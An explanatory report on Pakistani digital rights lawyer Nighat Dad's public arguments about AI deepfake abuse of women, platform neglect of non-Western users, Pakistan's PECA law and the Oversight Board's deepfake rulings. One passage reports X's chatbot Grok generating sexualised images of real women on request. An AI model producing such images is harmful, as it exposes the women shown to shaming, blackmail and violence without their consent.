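# Nighat Dad's public writing and speeches on AI, platforms and rights

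## Nighat Dad's work and the record of what she has said

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer and digital rights activist. She founded and directs the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a non-profit that has worked since 2013 on online abuse, privacy and free expression in Pakistan. She sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. She also served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in 2023 and 2024.

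In a decade of articles, interviews and talks, Dad has repeatedly made three arguments. The first is that abuse made with AI does the most harm to women in countries like Pakistan, where a woman can lose her livelihood or her safety because of a faked picture. The second is that social media platforms neglect most of their users, because they put most of their safety resources into the United States and Europe. The third is that a handful of countries and companies write the technology rules that everyone else has to follow.

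Dad usually calls the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East the "global majority". Other writers call the same regions the Global South or the majority world. The phrase is part of her argument because it reminds Western readers that companies design for a minority of their users and treat the rest as an afterthought.

### DRF and its helpline

Dad started out in criminal and family law, and her legal practice led her to work on online abuse. She also volunteered with women's rights organisations. By then, according to the Internet Society's *Digital abuse against women. Nighat's fight in Pakistan* (2016), she was collecting and answering many reports from women who had suffered digital harassment. She continued this work at the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), which offers legal aid, trains women, children and journalists in digital safety, and campaigns on internet policy.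 DRF's *About us* dates its work from 2013, but a 2023 DRF press release gives 2012 as the founding year.

Dad started the helpline after the murder of Qandeel Baloch, a Pakistani social media star, in the summer of 2016. The murder set off a wave of abuse against people who denounced it online. Dawn's *Nighat Dad, making safe online space for women possible* describes Dad's phone ringing constantly with calls from women who feared they would be next. She opened the helpline in her Lahore office that December. Dawn's *Battling for women rights online in midst of patriarchy* reports that she paid for it with $108,000 in prize money from a human rights award.

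The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) runs the free, confidential Digital Security Helpline, which for most of its existence was called the Cyber Harassment Helpline. DRF's *Help Desk* lists legal advice, help with securing accounts and devices, psychological counselling, and referral to other services. People call about impersonation, hate speech, defamation campaigns, doxxing (the publication of someone's private details) and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). DRF's *Digital Security Helpline* reports that the service has helped more than 22,700 people since 2016. In November 2025, DRF added a "threat lab" to deal with more complex digital attacks on journalists, human rights defenders and civil society groups, according to its *November 2025* (2025).

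DRF uses the term "technology-facilitated gender-based violence" for much of what the helpline handles. The term means abuse that targets a person because of their gender and is committed or made worse with digital tools. One form is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or intimate pictures, real or fabricated, that are made or shared without the consent of the person shown. A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. A sexual deepfake is also non-consensual intimate imagery. Its victim may never have posed for an intimate photograph, so the old advice not to take such pictures does not protect her.

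Dad draws her public claims from casework, and she says so. In her first widely read article, *Online harassment in Pakistan* (2016), she argued almost entirely from cases she had seen. One took place in Peshawar, a north-western city where many people speak Pashto. Two male students hacked women's Facebook profiles and threatened to publish their phone numbers, addresses and details of their relationships unless the women paid. The women complained to Facebook, which replied that the pages did not break its rules. Dad says this was because the teams handling the complaint knew no Pashto. Facebook eventually removed the pages, and federal investigators arrested the two men after the women reported them.

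That story contains most of what Dad has argued since. Men use a digital tool to extort women who have much to lose from exposure, the company fails to understand the complaint, and the women have to push until somebody acts. The helpline then received many more such complaints. Its staff document harmful posts, report them under the platform's own guidelines, and track what happens. After six years of this work, Dad claimed in *Safety and survival on Twitter around the world* to have a "front-seat view" of the systems that are supposed to protect users.

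A helpline caseworker who files a complaint and gets the wrong answer has direct evidence that the complaints system failed, and often a fair idea of why. She learns much less about how often it fails. People don't call a helpline when Facebook takes down an abusive post within the hour, so the caseload could overstate how often things go wrong. It could also understate it, because Dad's 2016 article describes women who hide their internet use from their families, and many of them would presumably never dare to call. DRF's surveys come closer to measuring frequency. TED reports that in one survey of 1,400 Pakistani women, 70 percent were afraid that someone would post their pictures without permission, and 40 percent had experienced stalking or harassment through messaging apps.

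The work has also shaped how she talks. In 2017 she told the Guardian about the guilt of wondering whether a woman might die because Dad had not answered a message in the middle of the night, according to Business Recorder's *Consequences of online violence against women different in Pakistan* (2017). That experience may help explain why her op-eds can seem impatient with talk of trade-offs.

Any lawyer who advises harassed women in Pakistan also has to deal with PECA, the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of August 2016, which the authorities can use against both online abusers and critics of the state. IDRC, a Canadian body that funds development research, counts Dad among the leading voices against the act. She thus asks the state for protection against abuse while wanting to limit its powers over speech. Critics say the act gives the government wide and vague powers over the internet,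 and the case of two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari-Hazir and Hadi Ali Chattha, is a current example of what they fear. Both were convicted under PECA over "anti-state" social media posts. The Supreme Court suspended their sentences and granted bail on 17 September 2026, but the authorities arrested both again within hours in an older case. International rights groups protested their detention that month in a joint statement, Front Line Defenders' *Pakistan*.

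### Her seats at Meta's Oversight Board and the UN

Facebook (now Meta) created the Oversight Board so that an outside body would make some of its hardest decisions about content. Mark Zuckerberg proposed it in 2018, and the Board began work in October 2020 with a $130 million trust from the company to cover its first six years, according to Startup Daily. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the Board, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses which cases to hear and considers whether Meta's decision fitted the company's policies, stated values and human rights commitments.

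The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, but its recommendations about Meta's rules, which affect billions of people, are not binding. The Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) counts more than 250 recommendations so far and classes 60 percent of them as "implemented or in progress".

Dad was one of the Oversight Board's first 20 members, announced in May 2020. Dawn's *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content* (2020) quotes her as saying she joined because she believed in the "power, influence & independence" the Board would have. The Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* still listed her in April 2026. Carozza and San Martín, two of the Board's leaders, write in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that members can serve up to three terms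 of three years each, so a founding member could stay until about 2029.

Dad's seat on Meta's Oversight Board is relevant to how readers judge her work. Few critics of social media companies have seen as much of how one of them decides cases, but Meta pays for the Board, and her publishers do not always mention her seat on it. In a December 2022 article, she asked whether platforms other than Twitter had "invested in oversight mechanisms", which fairly describes what Meta had done in setting up the Board. The author's note on that article mentioned only her post at DRF.

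Her UN role, as a member of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, was shorter and is over. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the body on 26 October 2023 to analyse how countries might govern AI together and to recommend what they should do. It could advise governments but had no power over them. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, and served in a personal capacity for 12 months, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Dad therefore did not represent Pakistan. The body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

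On the day of her appointment, Dad issued a statement through the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's High-level Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She said she wanted to bring "a global majority world perspective" to the discussions and draw attention to the threats that marginalised communities already face. The statement acknowledges that AI brings opportunities but is mostly about the risks. By contrast, when Guterres announced the body, he spoke of the chance for developing economies to leapfrog outdated technologies (Dawn, 2023).

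Several biographies, including Tech Policy Press' *Nighat Dad* and the Internet Governance Forum's *Nighat Dad*, still present this appointment as current, although it has ended. The UN has since set up a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI, but Dad is not a member. The Pakistani listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* is Bilal Mateen, a physician by training who works on AI in health. The Digital Rights Foundation's *October 2026* (2026), a newsletter from mid-November, still gives Dad's title as Executive Director. According to a conference biography from April 2026, she also belongs to a group of technology leaders who advise the French government.

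### Articles, interviews and talks

Dad has expressed her views in short pieces for general readers, remarks to reporters and conference appearances, rather than in a treatise. Some of these record much more of her reasoning than others.

Three signed articles set out her thinking at length. Amnesty International published the first in January 2016, with a note that the views were hers and not its policy. The other two appeared on Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, on 16 December 2022 and 12 January 2024, according to Context's *Nighat Dad*. The earlier one is about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. The later one, *The deepfake elections are here* (Dad, 2024), is about AI in that year's election campaigns. She has also written for the Pakistani press. *Online freedoms* (Dad, 2023), an opinion piece for the newspaper Dawn, called for more money for fact-checking and for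 governments to put data protection first.

In these three short op-eds, each several hundred words long, Dad asserts more than she documents. In 2016, for instance, she wrote that almost half of reported cyber crimes involve women being harassed on social media, but she gave no source. None of the three is about sexual abuse made with AI, the subject for which people now most often seek her out. The closest she comes is a mention of "photoshopped pictures" in 2016, years before anyone could produce a convincing fake by typing a sentence.

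Press interviews fill some of that gap, but they usually quote only a sentence or two, which is decent evidence of what she thinks but gives little of her reasoning and can make her sound blunter than she does in her own writing. Media Diversity Institute's *From manipulation to the ballot box* quotes her as saying that "common people in Pakistan were the victims of their disinformation", in reference to deceptive AI videos that Imran Khan's party shared around Pakistan's 2024 election. In her own article that January, she had noted that AI-generated audio of Khan, the jailed former prime minister, was labelled as synthetic, then asked whether audiences could tell the difference anyway. The two remarks are compatible because they concern different clips, but a reader who saw only the quotation would miss the distinction she drew.

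Dad speaks at greater length in recorded interviews. In Tahaffuz's video *Digital Rights in the Age of AI* (February 2026), Usama Khilji interviews her about privacy, deepfakes and Pakistan's lack of data protection. The title and written description are the publisher's words, so only what Dad says on the recording can be attributed to her.

The written records of her recent talks need the most care because other people wrote them. In April 2026 she took part in HumanX, a technology conference in San Francisco, where she joined a roundtable called "Whose Safety? Whose AI?". According to the description in HumanX's *Nighat Dad*, AI systems "are not neutral" and a few countries hold the power over them. This sounds very like Dad, but it is publicity copy, printed above an invitation to buy tickets, and an organiser may have written all of it. In late October she spoke at three sessions of the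 Mozilla Festival in Barcelona. DRF's newsletter reports that she called for "principled engagement with platforms" but doesn't include her account of what makes engagement principled. A year earlier, she joined an event on online safety run by the UN's population agency. DRF's summary similarly reports that she outlined the problems with online safety laws in the region, without naming the laws or the problems.

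DRF's own publications are another easy source of misattribution. The organisation publishes a lot on AI, and although Dad is answerable for it as director, other people wrote much of it. For example, in *When Reality is Manufactured*, Saddia Mazhar quotes a professor in Lahore who says that AI fact-checking software is largely ineffective in Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto and Balochi. This is consistent with Dad's complaint about Facebook and Pashto, and she may well agree with it, but the argument is Mazhar's and the professor's.

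Her three positions are therefore not equally well documented. The charge that platforms neglect most of their users is the best documented, because she made it at length under her own name in December 2022. Her claim about women is well documented for online abuse in general, but depends more on interviews when it concerns AI. Her complaint about who writes the rules has the least support in her own writing, where it appears in a line in the 2022 article about people who have "always been the recipients" of other countries' technology and in her statement on joining the UN body. The most quotable version of that complaint is in the HumanX programme.

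## How AI abuse harms women in Pakistan

This is a rough summary of Dad's argument about AI-made abuse of women, pieced together from her 2016 article, her remarks to reporters and DRF's press releases. AI has made it easy to fake a compromising picture of a woman. In Pakistan, such a picture harms her family's reputation as well as her own, so it can hurt her even when the people who see it doubt that it is real. She may lose her job, her marriage, her safety or her public voice before the police or a platform acts.

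### What AI changed

Dad's 2016 article described several kinds of abuse, including photoshopped pictures. The case that shocked her most involved a real video. Some men filmed the rape of a teacher in a remote village and sent the video from phone to phone. The accused were jailed, but the teacher could not go back to her pupils because the village blamed her. Dad's later account of deepfakes follows the same pattern, in which a man exposes a woman and her community punishes her for it.

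In March 2024, Dad described generative AI as "photoshopping in a more sophisticated manner" in Index on Censorship's *The journalists being threatened with artificial intelligence* (2024). She worried that people could make fakes very quickly and that viewers would struggle to tell them from originals. By December 2025 she was talking about who could make them, saying in Dawn's *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* (2025) that "with just a photo and a free app, anyone can manufacture a scandal". She said AI had "lowered the barrier for abuse" and that the new tools were "intensifying old patriarchal patterns of control, blackmail, and public shaming".

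Dad thinks AI has made fakes easier to produce but hasn't changed the motives behind them or how people treat the victim. That claim is narrower than "a disturbing new frontier of gender-based violence", a phrase from the same interview, and easier to defend. A blackmailer now needs only a woman's profile photo. Before these apps, he needed either a real intimate picture, which usually meant knowing her or hacking her, or the skill to edit one convincingly. Usama Khilji, a digital rights activist, told Dawn about an abuser who boasted that he no longer had to throw acid at a woman, because an AI video could destroy her without leaving a trace.

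Within weeks of Dad's interview, some abusers no longer needed a separate app to undress women in photographs. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of Elon Musk's platform X did it by typing a request to its built-in chatbot, Grok, under a post. In *The refusal to feel shame*, an essay published by DRF, Mehar Khursheed describes watching Grok put a journalist in a bikini within seconds. She repeats an estimate of three million sexualised images in 11 days without saying who made it, so the figure gives only a rough sense of scale. In an example that bears more directly on Dad's argument, a user asked Grok to dress a woman in transparent lingerie but keep her hijab on, because the insult depended on her modesty.

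### Why a doubted fake still does damage

In her remarks on AI, Dad talks about scandal and shaming but mostly leaves honour implicit. Dawn's *Deepfakes weaponised to target Pakistan's women leaders* (2024), a story by the news agency AFP, reports that a Pakistani woman's standing typically depends on her "honour", meaning her modesty and chastity, and that people, often relatives, kill hundreds of women every year for supposedly damaging it. Sadaf Khan of the non-profit Media Matters for Democracy told AFP that after a deepfake "the honour of the entire family is lost". The fake doesn't have to be pornographic. In October 2024 AFP debunked a video in which a regional lawmaker, Meena Majeed, appeared to hug the chief minister of Balochistan. The caption called it an insult to Baloch culture.

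A marketing professional in Karachi, who spoke to Dawn under the name Maria, experienced this as a private person. Three months before her wedding, she posted an engagement photo on Instagram. A former boyfriend she had not been in contact with for two years saw it and told her he had saved pictures of her for such an occasion. The pictures showed her hugging him and contained no nudity. He doctored them and sent them to the man she was going to marry. She and her fiancé had a huge fight, and the engagement ended. Maria was depressed for months. Her family was disappointed but supported her, and she now says her *izzat*, or honour, is intact.

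That story illustrates most of Dad's argument, but the part about AI is weakly supported. Dawn presents the pictures as a deepfake, but the man altered real photographs, and Dawn doesn't say what he used to do it. An unaltered picture of the hug might also have ended the engagement.

Azma Bokhari, Punjab's information minister, was the target of a far more explicit fake but fared better. In 2024 someone put her face on the sexualised body of an Indian actor, and the clip spread quickly. She went quiet for days, then went to the Lahore High Court, where she says she has to "remind people again and again" that the video is fake. But she was still a minister in December 2025, when she told Dawn that the deepfake had not produced the "desired results".

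Bokhari could deny the video on television and in court, while Maria had to convince one man in private, shortly before a wedding. That difference probably mattered more than how explicit the pictures were. It also suggests that some of the worst harm falls on women who are not public figures, although Dad told Dawn that most targets were.

Fakes may keep harming women even after everybody knows that anyone can make one, as the case of Shukria Ismail, a young television journalist from the conservative district of Kurram, suggests. In March 2024 her sister found a fake Facebook profile in her name with a sexually explicit cover image. Someone was also sending obscene messages to relatives and to people who had old property disputes with her father. A relative with a grudge turned out to be involved. Ismail's family never blamed her, yet they made her give up journalism, and nearly two years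 later she had not gone back. The people closest to her knew the truth, but this did not protect her career because they could not control what everyone else believed.

Dawn's account of Ismail's case does not mention AI, and the campaign against Mona Alam, a prominent news anchor, did not use it. Her attackers put her name on a real video of a sex worker, which other people had already passed off as showing a British-Pakistani singer. These cases support Dad's account of why such images hurt. They also show that abusers could do this without AI, so any harm AI adds must come mainly from letting more people do it to more women.

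The most detailed evidence on honour comes from Chayn's *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026). Chayn, a non-profit that supports survivors of abuse, interviewed 64 people between July 2025 and February 2026: 32 survivors, 18 other women and members of gender minorities from Pakistan and its diaspora, and 14 experts such as lawyers and platform staff. The interviewees thought many kinds of images could be dangerous, including AI images made from someone's face and ordinary photos showing uncovered hair, a dance at a social event, or someone out at night or beside a man from outside the family.

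Survivors told Chayn about lost jobs, forced marriages, violence from relatives and fear of being killed. Some of their fathers could not work, and some of their sisters lost their marriage prospects. But interviewees also said that a family's support made a material difference to survivors. Khursheed's essay recounts a story she heard from a working-class woman in Karachi. A man had made a deepfake of the woman's neighbour, who was about to pay him because she feared that her husband would believe it and murder her. The woman told her neighbour to dare him to send it to the whole family and promised to stand with her, and the man backed off.

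Chayn's interviews can show how these images do harm, but not how often. They also aren't an independent check on Dad's claims, because DRF was a partner in the research and Chayn thanks her by name. Some outside support comes from Britain, where Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* records 39 reports of "culturally sensitive" images that did not meet the UK's legal standard for an intimate image, such as a picture of a woman without the hijab she usually wears. Dad's view that women in places like Pakistan suffer most is plausible because the punishments there can be so severe, but none of this research compares what the same fake does to women in different countries.

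### What the helpline has counted

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) helpline received 3,171 complaints in 2024, of which 2,741 concerned cyber harassment. Women were the targets in 85 percent of its cases of non-consensual intimate imagery and 81 percent of its cases of image-based abuse, a wider category that includes non-sexual pictures, according to DRF's *Over 20,000 cases of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2025). Men brought 42 percent of the cases in 2025, most often about financial fraud and hacking, so women's higher share of image-related cases isn't simply because men don't call.

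*Annual Report Digital Security Helpline* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026) counts 3,012 new cases in 2025 and classifies only 32 of them, about 1%, under generative AI or deepfakes. Thirty of the 32 came from women or trans women, which fits Dad's claim about who suffers. But there were fewer AI cases than in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the December 2025 interview in which, according to Dawn, she said the helpline had seen a steady rise in cases of deepfake pornography, doctored images, voice manipulation and AI-powered impersonation.

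Dad may have had a longer period in mind. The helpline's manager, Hyra Basit, already described a rise in such complaints in Dawn's *Report notes use of AI for violence against women* (2024). Or she may have been counting all edited pictures. Sarwar and colleagues include manipulated images in the 361 cases of image-based abuse they logged in 2025, but don't say how many involved AI.

*Digital Threats Against At-Risk Communities in Pakistan* (Baloch, 2026) lists 514 entries for image-based abuse from women and trans women between May 2024 and December 2025. This figure is larger but has the same problem, because the category mixes deepfakes with ordinary edits and one complaint can produce several entries. Dad is more careful in her foreword to the 2025 helpline report than in her interview. She writes that AI is "reshaping the landscape of online harm" but doesn't claim that cases have increased,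 and she wants the helpline to use AI to spot threats earlier.

Sarwar and colleagues warn against reading the fall as good news. They suggest there may be fewer cases targeting private individuals while people make more AI content about incidents in the news. A later Digital Rights Foundation study, *Violation Even After Death* by Maria Nazar and Sara Imran, describes such content. After the rape and murder of a seven-year-old girl, Muntaha Zahra, in Sargodha in June 2026, Nazar and Imran analysed more than 60 posts and comments on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. They found over 20 TikTok accounts devoted to the case, posting at least four or five AI videos every day with likenesses of the child and the suspect. Many of the videos were made to win sympathy for the suspect. Some of the accounts were new, and others had switched from their usual AI filler.

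This is good evidence for Dad's point about how cheap AI abuse is. Strangers with no grudge against the girl could dramatise her murder day after day to attract viewers, and she was no longer alive to report it to a helpline. But Dad usually describes a different kind of abuse, in which a man uses a fake to control a living woman. Also, 60 posts from the aftermath of one notorious crime can't establish how common such videos are.

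The helpline's low count of deepfakes doesn't prove that they are rare, because it includes only people who chose to call. In 2025, three quarters of callers had learned of the service through social media. Punjab accounted for 69.5 percent of the cases and Balochistan for 3 percent, a gap that Sarwar and colleagues attribute partly to poor access and low awareness. DRF research cited by Dawn found that 55 percent of women in the media had experienced online abuse, but only 14.2 percent had sought help.

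Some victims never learn that a fake exists. Mortimer gives this as a reason why the British helpline had only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images among 4,390 direct contacts in 2025. This explanation works less well for the abuse that worries Dad, because a man who wants to blackmail a woman or wreck her engagement has to let her or her family see the fake, whereas one who makes it to impress his friends can hide it from her. If many cases of blackmail or wrecked engagements are missing from DRF's count, fear of reporting is the likelier reason. The count also ends just as the Grok episode began, so the figures for 2026 will better show whether easier tools bring in more cases.

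Dad has sometimes used a much larger number. "Nearly one in four women globally are already experiencing AI-enabled abuse," she said in Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in Cases Involving Minors Flags Urgent Child Online Safety Crisis* (2026). Sarwar and colleagues trace the figure to *Tipping Point*, a 2025 UN Women study of violence against women in public life. Journalists and activists receive far more abuse than most people, so it is a mistake to apply the figure to all women. Khursheed's essay includes another popular statistic, that 90 percent of deepfakes target women. She quotes it from a writer who credits a DRF report, and she names no original study, so it is better not to use it.

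### Complaints, cases and convictions

Dad says that the scale and invisibility of AI abuse make it "harder than ever for survivors to find redress", which is why she wants platforms to take fakes down faster. Naurah Khurshid's *Gendered Disinformation* (2025) reports that in 2023 the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA), which then handled cybercrime, received 1,200 complaints about deepfakes and investigated 12. Her source is a newspaper article, and numbers that round should be checked against the agency's own records. For cybercrime of all kinds, Dawn reports 92 convictions in 1,375 cases that year, just under 7 percent. That rate isn't specific to deepfakes or to women, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the share of deepfake complaints that were investigated.

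Redress was already hard to get before AI, so these figures don't show that AI made it harder. Dad says Gharidah Farooqi, a television anchor, faces more attacks than any other journalist. Farooqi first became a target in 2014, when people posted morphed photos of her with sexist comments. Ten years later she told Index on Censorship that the FIA had acted only on the latest of her eight complaints. By then someone had published her address and phone number, and she was getting rape and death threats.

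Alam's complaint made more progress at first. The FIA arrested the first people to spread the video and seized their phones. Then the agency's director general was removed in February 2025 and, by her account, his successors abandoned the case. Meanwhile, the campaign had moved to accounts in Dubai and India with millions of followers.

For most women the obstacles start earlier. The National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), which replaced the FIA's cybercrime wing, has offices in only 15 cities. Its online complaint system often fails to respond, and even when it works, complainants have to visit an office to verify their complaint. In 2025, only 51 percent of the helpline's cyber harassment cases came from a city with an NCCIA office. A woman hiding the abuse from her family will find it hard to explain a day's journey to see an investigator. Telling them may not help. One woman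 endured fake obscene profiles for five years before she told her husband, and he refused to go to the FIA because he thought involving the police would make things worse.

The new agency can move quickly. In April 2026 Farooqi was covering talks between the United States and Iran in Islamabad when thousands of posts attacked her over her clothes, some of them with deepfakes. Khursheed reports that on 24 April Farooqi announced that the NCCIA had arrested a man for circulating the fakes, and thanked the agency for tracking him down. She is a nationally known journalist with a state honour and more than a decade's experience of online attacks, and few of the women who call the helpline have either.

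## What platforms and governments owe their users

Dad made her fullest case against platforms in December 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Musk had made deep cuts to its safety teams and had just dissolved its Trust and Safety Council. Dad argued that Twitter's safety measures had never worked for most of the world. Twitter had spent far less on the safety of users in the global majority than on those in the global north, so Musk's cuts brought Americans and Europeans "in step with where the rest of the world has already been".

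She also blamed Twitter's previous management for never building transparent systems that gave users some power over how the platform handled abuse, which left little to constrain the new owner. Protections that depend on the wishes of a company's current executives can end when those executives leave, and she asked whether other platforms had safeguards that would survive a change of ownership.

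Dad gave no budget figures to support her claim about spending. She relied on what DRF's helpline staff had seen, such as fake hashtags that trended for hours before Twitter took them down. That is good evidence that Twitter did badly in Pakistan, but the staff couldn't see how quickly it acted in the United States.

Better evidence of unequal treatment comes from Meta. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, in June 2026 Meta had a special form for reporting intimate images, with a separate option for deepfakes, but only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Meta was planning to extend the form to the rest of the United States. Indian users didn't have it, even though India's legal deadline is stricter than America's. India requires platforms to remove such images within 24 hours of a complaint, while a 2025 American act allows 48.

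Dad doesn't think unhappy users can simply leave a platform. In Dad and Ahmed's *Skoll World Forum Interviews* (2024), she described women in Pakistan's tribal areas whose families don't let them out of the house but who can use Facebook or TikTok. She returned to the point in June 2025, in a session for legislators at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Session 3 Click with Care Protecting Vulnerable Groups Online* (2025), she said that people in the North could talk of moving to Mastodon or Bluesky, but that users in her region were less digitally literate and were comfortable with the platforms they had. She also doubted that anyone in the room had a contact at X (formerly Twitter) who would deal with a complaint.

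Dad thinks platforms owe their users something in large part because those users depend on them. A company that provides a woman's only contact with people outside her family has more power over her than one she could easily replace.

At the same session she criticised Meta for looking for less abuse itself and relying more on users to report it. She said that many South Asian users don't know how to report a post and that the reporting systems are in English. Meta still searches for some abuse without waiting for reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many people had already seen the ads.

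### Deepfakes in elections

In her January 2024 article on election deepfakes, Dad discussed what platforms, parties and editors owe voters. More than 50 countries were due to hold elections that year. In Bangladesh, AFP had found numerous articles praising Sheikh Hasina's government by supposedly independent experts with dubious credentials and fake photographs, who might not have existed. In Pakistan, Imran Khan's party had played an AI version of his voice at a virtual rally while he was in prison. The Economist had also published an article under Khan's name, which he later claimed AI had written. His media team then said he had written it himself.

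Dad concluded that deepfakes and other synthetic media can influence voters and "eventually affect the results of elections", but her examples don't show this. The Bangladeshi fraud, as she describes it, lay in inventing expert authors, which people could do long before AI. The main opposition boycotted the election Hasina won, so the articles can hardly have decided it. Khan's audio carried a disclaimer, and Dad was writing four weeks before Pakistan voted. She acknowledged that nobody yet knew how election observers would measure the effect of synthetic media.

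Showing that a fake changed an election result would require estimating how many people saw it, how many of them changed their vote because of it, and whether the race was close enough for those votes to matter. Dad had no such estimates. Her claim is a reasonable warning about what could happen in a close election, but she presented it as a "harsh truth".

Her argument about trust was stronger. Readers of a well-known magazine could not tell who had written one of its articles, and the people who should have known gave different answers. She argued that this problem is worse where TikTok, Facebook and YouTube are the whole internet for most people and their main source of news.

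Khan's speech is also an awkward example for someone who defends free expression. AFP noted in a story on deepfakes of women leaders that the AI voice let him campaign from prison. Dad mostly treated it as a possible deception, although voters had an obvious interest in hearing from an opposition leader whom the state had jailed. A clear label would seem to address both concerns, though she doubted that it was enough.

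### Faster removal and free speech

Dad wants platforms to take down sexual abuse quickly, and she also calls free speech a feminist issue. She explained why in the AHA Foundation's *Pakistani lawyer, digital rights activist, and member of Facebook's Content Oversight Board* (2023). Censors acting in the name of morality remove information about reproductive health, which women need most, and criminal defamation laws silence women who speak publicly about being harassed. She doesn't see safety and free speech as "a binary choice", because a woman who fears the consequences of posting isn't free to speak either.

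Dad opposes blocking whole sites. Pakistan banned X after the February 2024 election, when allegations of vote tampering were spreading there. The ban was still in force that December, when Dad told AFP that blocking was "a quick solution for the government" and violated people's rights to expression and information. Opposing such bans is compatible with wanting abusive posts taken down. Removing one faked sexual video leaves everybody else free to talk, whereas a ban on X also silences the women who use it to complain about abuse.

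Deciding who can order a removal is harder. PECA, the 2016 cybercrime law, prohibits sharing photos or videos of someone without consent "in a manner that harms a person". A woman could use this provision against a man who posts a deepfake of her. Read literally, it might also help an official who was filmed taking a bribe. Bokhari, the Punjab minister and deepfake victim, wants a stronger law and better investigators. Digital rights activists reply that the government already uses the law to suppress dissent.

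At the 2025 session, Dad said that restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, which roughly means they should go no further than the harm requires. She complained that many countries ignore these limits and that some platforms comply with large numbers of government takedown requests. She spoke well of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms, but feared that governments in her region would write worse laws. Raoul Manuel, a member of the Philippine parliament, gave an example of what can go wrong. His government and Meta had told a hearing that they had an unwritten agreement on takedown requests, with no law defining what the government could ask Meta to remove.

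Anusha Rahman Khan, the former minister who brought in PECA, was in the audience and said that interest groups with commercial backing had fought her law. She said governments should "stop begging" the platforms, and that in Pakistan a single slur can make a girl jump from a window before anyone has removed the post. Dad says something very similar about shame, but Khan used the point to argue for more state power.

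Dad replied that civil society has to criticise draft laws and that accountability must cover "all powerful actors, government and platforms". Her reply was a fair defence of campaigners, but it didn't address the situation of the girl at the window, who needs somebody to act the same day and may have only a flawed law to turn to.

In her Skoll interview, Dad said that people who call the helpline about intimate images want the abuse to stop "right now", and that an oppressive government may not be the right body to stop it. A decade earlier she had been "an activist shouting from the edges". She now works with companies because they are "here to stay", and because she would rather see them improve than see such governments write bad regulations. Meta can help a victim by removing a fake under its own rules, without the police gaining new powers.

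This is her best way of fitting the two commitments together, but it has a cost.

 

Quick removal helps anyone who files a complaint, including a man who falsely reports a feminist's video. In 2022 Dad herself criticised "overbroad censorship" by clumsy automated systems. Her approach therefore works better for sexual images of real people, where consent gives a fairly clear test, than for disinformation, where somebody has to decide what is true.

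### The Oversight Board and sexual deepfakes

Since July 2024, the Oversight Board has been trying to get Meta to adopt a consent test like this. A panel of five members prepares each ruling and a majority of the full Board approves it, so a ruling doesn't show what any one member thinks. But when Dad told the legislators in 2025 what "we" had recommended the year before, she clearly supported it.

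The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) compared how Meta had handled two AI-generated nudes. One, on Instagram, resembled a public figure from India. A user reported it as pornography, but Meta's system closed the report because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. The system also closed the user's appeal, and Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case. The other image resembled an American public figure and appeared in a Facebook group for AI creations. Meta deleted it automatically because an identical picture was already in its bank of banned images. When the Board asked why the Indian image wasn't in the bank, Meta said it had relied on media reports about the American one and had found none about the Indian one.

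Dad asked the legislators how such a system could help ordinary women whose cases newspapers don't report. She got one detail wrong when she said the Indian image "wasn't even flagged", because a user had reported it and appealed. Two cases about famous women can't establish how Meta treats whole regions. But if Meta waits for journalists to notice a fake, it will fail private individuals everywhere, including in America.

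At the time, Meta banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop" under its bullying rules. The Board recommended that Meta move the ban to its rules on sexual exploitation, replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and replace "photoshop" with a broader term. Its fourth and most important recommendation was that Meta treat signs that a sexual image was AI-generated or manipulated as evidence that the person shown hadn't consented.

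Meta added AI-generated images to its rule on non-consensual intimate imagery in October 2025 and counted the Oversight Board's first recommendation as done. The Board disagreed and said Meta had merely "reframed" it. In its progress report for late 2025, Meta said it didn't expect to adopt the recommended word "non-consensual" and was still working on a replacement for "photoshop". In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) introduced that progress report for Meta as a milestone of "genuine transformation".

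In a second case, from September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day, two users reported it and one of them appealed, but no human reviewed it until the Oversight Board asked about it. Meta then left it up for adults. It said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she hadn't reported the video.

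The user who appealed to the Board said the woman in the video was a friend who had closed her account. Meta acknowledged it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself. A woman who has left Instagram, perhaps because of the abuse, is unlikely to see such a video, let alone report it.

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) sent the Board a comment on this case in February 2026. Its *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026) carries the organisation's name, not Dad's. DRF argued that platforms should presume a private person hasn't consented whenever there are credible signs of impersonation or AI manipulation. It said an age limit is an inadequate remedy because shaming and threats continue whatever the viewers' age.

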